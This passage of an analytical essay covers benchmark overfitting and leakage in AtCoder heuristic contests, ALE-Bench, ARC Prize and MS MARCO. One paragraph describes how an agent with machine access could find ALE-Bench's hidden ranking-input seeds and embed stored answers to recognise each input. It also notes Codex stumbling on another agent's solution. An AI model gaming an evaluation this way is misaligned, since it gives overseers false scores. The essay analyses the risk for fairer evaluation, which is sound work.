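In a long AHC, only the last valid submission counts, so there is no selection on the hidden inputs. This puts more risk on entrants, who cannot replace a faulty program submitted within 30 minutes of the end. In the rules of AHC003, AtCoder warned them to take particular care then.

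### Waiting times and local search

In a ten-day contest, a 30-minute wait between submissions allows 480 submissions, and a five-hour wait would allow 48. This tenfold cut would reduce the selection bias among equally good submissions by only about a quarter, but would reduce an attacker's gain on a leaderboard vulnerable to a boosting attack by about two thirds.

Neither limit applies to tests an agent runs on its own machine. At ALE-Agent's speed of about ten seconds per program, an agent could test 180 programs during a 30-minute wait and submit only the best, provided the language model wrote them fast enough. Over ten days, it would run 86,400 local tests and receive 480 official scores.

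This local search reveals nothing about the official inputs, so it doesn't weaken the hidden set. But it favours whoever has the most computing power, which AtCoder addresses in separate rules. *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* describes automatically generating and selecting many programs as extremely powerful in short contests. It calls the restrictions a preventive measure to keep contests fair when human involvement is minimal and computing resources largely determine the result.

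The rules still allow many other uses of AI, such as asking a language model for ideas, having it fix bugs, or having it write code from a description in ordinary language (AtCoder, 2025). AtCoder's concern is large-scale automated search, which a longer wait between submissions would do little to limit.

### The cost of a third set

An entrant can also keep a third set of instances out of the search and use it only to choose the final submission, as AIRA2 did with a tenth of its labelled data.

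In a heuristic contest, a third set requires only more computing time. When people have to label the data, each additional set leaves fewer labeled examples for training or for the other sets.

Suppose a hospital has 300 labelled scans. If the organiser withholds 100 for the provisional score and 100 for the final score, entrants have 100 for training. At an accuracy of 80 percent, the final score has a standard error of 4 points. Withholding 50 for each score would double the training data to 200 scans but raise the standard error to 5.7 points. If an entrant then sets aside 40 of those 200 scans to choose between models, each model's score on them has a standard error of 6.3 points.

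The entrant can get some of this data back by retraining the chosen method on all the available scans before submitting. The retrained model is usually at least as good, but the entrant has no unused scans left to check it on.

### When organisers reuse a hidden set

A hidden set is fully hidden only in the first contest that uses it. When an organiser reuses it, the first contest's final scores serve as feedback, because entrants know which methods won and start from those. Some of those methods won partly because they happened to suit the hidden instances. The leak is slow, since each score carries little information and the scores go to different people, but it continues as long as the set stays in use.

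In an extreme case, ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. A system that solves half of such tasks in the long run has a standard error of 5 percentage points on 100 of them. If 10,000 equally good systems had independent results, the best would score about 19 points above its long-run rate. If the systems' results on each task had a correlation of 0.6, the excess would be about 12 points. Most of the real submissions were probably much weaker than the best, so fewer systems were competing for the top score. With only 100 serious competitors and the same correlation, the excess would be about 8 points. These figures do not include the effect of adaptation from one contest to the next.

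The guarantee for candidates fixed in advance is similarly loose. With 100 tasks and 95 percent confidence, a single system's score is guaranteed to be within 14 points of its true value, but for 10,000 systems the guarantee is only that every score is within 25 points. Replacing the tasks would remove the adaptation that has built up, while adding new tasks to the old ones would only dilute it.

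Search engine researchers had examined the problem earlier. MS MARCO is a collection of search queries and documents, and its public leaderboards rank systems by how high they place relevant results. In *MS MARCO*, Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021) checked whether the top systems on the document leaderboard also did well on queries that had never counted toward a public score. Every submission had to include results for 45 such private queries as well as the 5,793 public ones.

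They first tested whether the leader owed its place to luck on a few public queries. They drew 1,000 bootstrap samples from the public queries and ranked the systems on each one. The leader came first in 91.2 percent of the samples, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The test can't rule out adaptation, because the samples contain only queries that entrants had been scored on.

On the private queries, the leader's average rank over 1,000 such samples was about third or fourth, depending on the measure. With a second, more thorough set of relevance labels, it was fifth or sixth.

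The drop may not be due to overfitting. Sampling noise is about 11 times as large with 45 queries as with 5,793, and a system in first place can only move down. Some competing systems had probably also trained on earlier labels of the more thorough kind, so comparing systems on such labels introduces a distribution shift that favours those competitors. Craswell and colleagues argue that a system that led only through overfitting would not have stayed in the top five of about forty. The institution that submitted the system had made only two submissions, compared with 12 from the most active institution.

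MS MARCO allowed each group two submissions a month, only one of which could be a minor variation on earlier work. Craswell and colleagues point out that this limit doesn't prevent overfitting across groups. If many groups share code and submit slight variations of the same method, one of them may score well by chance. A group can also combine methods that have scored well for others, which selects on the test queries even if the group makes few submissions itself.

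Craswell and colleagues consider a yearly evaluation called TREC safer because its participants submit once, before anyone has seen results on that year's queries. TREC needs new queries and relevance judgments every year, and scores from different years are not directly comparable. The old queries remain available as a test collection, which researchers can use as often as they like without telling anyone. Craswell and colleagues regard this kind of reuse as the worst case, because papers tend to report only successful attempts.

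### When a past contest becomes a benchmark

ALE-Bench reuses AHC problems in this way. Imajuku and colleagues have published the 40 problem statements, the scoring programs, the input generators, the human rankings and the evaluation software. Since users run the evaluation themselves, the original ranking inputs or their seeds must be accessible to them.

The benchmark relies on rules to keep the inputs hidden from agents. An agent must not use information about the ranking inputs beyond what it can infer from the generator, and must not look at the detailed scores of individual human entrants. It may search the web for general programming knowledge, but may not visit pages that contain "AtCoder", "AHC" or the name of the problem. Nobody may help the agent once it receives the problem.

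These rules work if developers want a fair result and keep the agent away from the files. An agent with access to the whole machine may find the seeds by accident, much as Codex found another agent's unfinished solution in the Quran experiment. In some contests, the seeds would be easy to exploit. An answer to AHC006 consists of 50 orders and a sequence of 100 stops, which fits into about 95 bytes. Answers to all 100 ranking inputs would take less than 10 kilobytes, and the benchmark allows programs of up to 512 kilobytes. The program would only have to recognise each input from its first few coordinates and print the stored answer.

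Repeated scoring can cause overfitting even when everyone follows the rules. Each attempt at a problem is limited to one private evaluation, but many people can make attempts, and one developer can test many versions of an agent. In one experiment, Imajuku and colleagues ran 22 language models in three programming languages, which by itself required scoring each problem's ranking inputs 66 times. None of those runs used another's result. But a developer who tests 66 versions of an agent and publishes the best average has selected on the ranking inputs, even though no version received a score before its final submission. Chance will probably inflate the published average too, because an agent's results vary from run to run and the best version is likely to have had lucky runs.

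Imajuku and colleagues also offer a smaller, ten-problem version of the benchmark, which takes fewer resources to run but is noisier. For long contests, it uses only the first 10 percent of the ranking inputs and recalculates the human ranking on them, which roughly triples the margin of error. The fixed list for local tests shrinks from 50 inputs to five. Under the assumptions above, an agent that relied on those five could distinguish only programs that differ by more than about 4 percent. An agent can avoid this problem by generating more inputs.

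A language model may also have seen solutions to old contests during training. Imajuku and colleagues found no noticeable difference between each model's results on contests held before and after its training cutoff. An AHC organiser also read the 12 best-performing AI-written programs from one experiment and found none that closely resembled a human submission. Neither check would detect developers selecting agents by their scores on the ranking inputs.

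AtCoder could use the generators to draw new ranking inputs for an old problem and rerun the human entrants' programs on them, a remedy most Kaggle competitions lack. People and agents would then again compete on inputs nobody had been scored on. In contests with relative scoring, AtCoder would have to rerun every program that affects the scores. Solutions memorised in training should work on any input from the same generator, so only new problems would help against them. Imajuku and colleagues plan to keep adding new problems.
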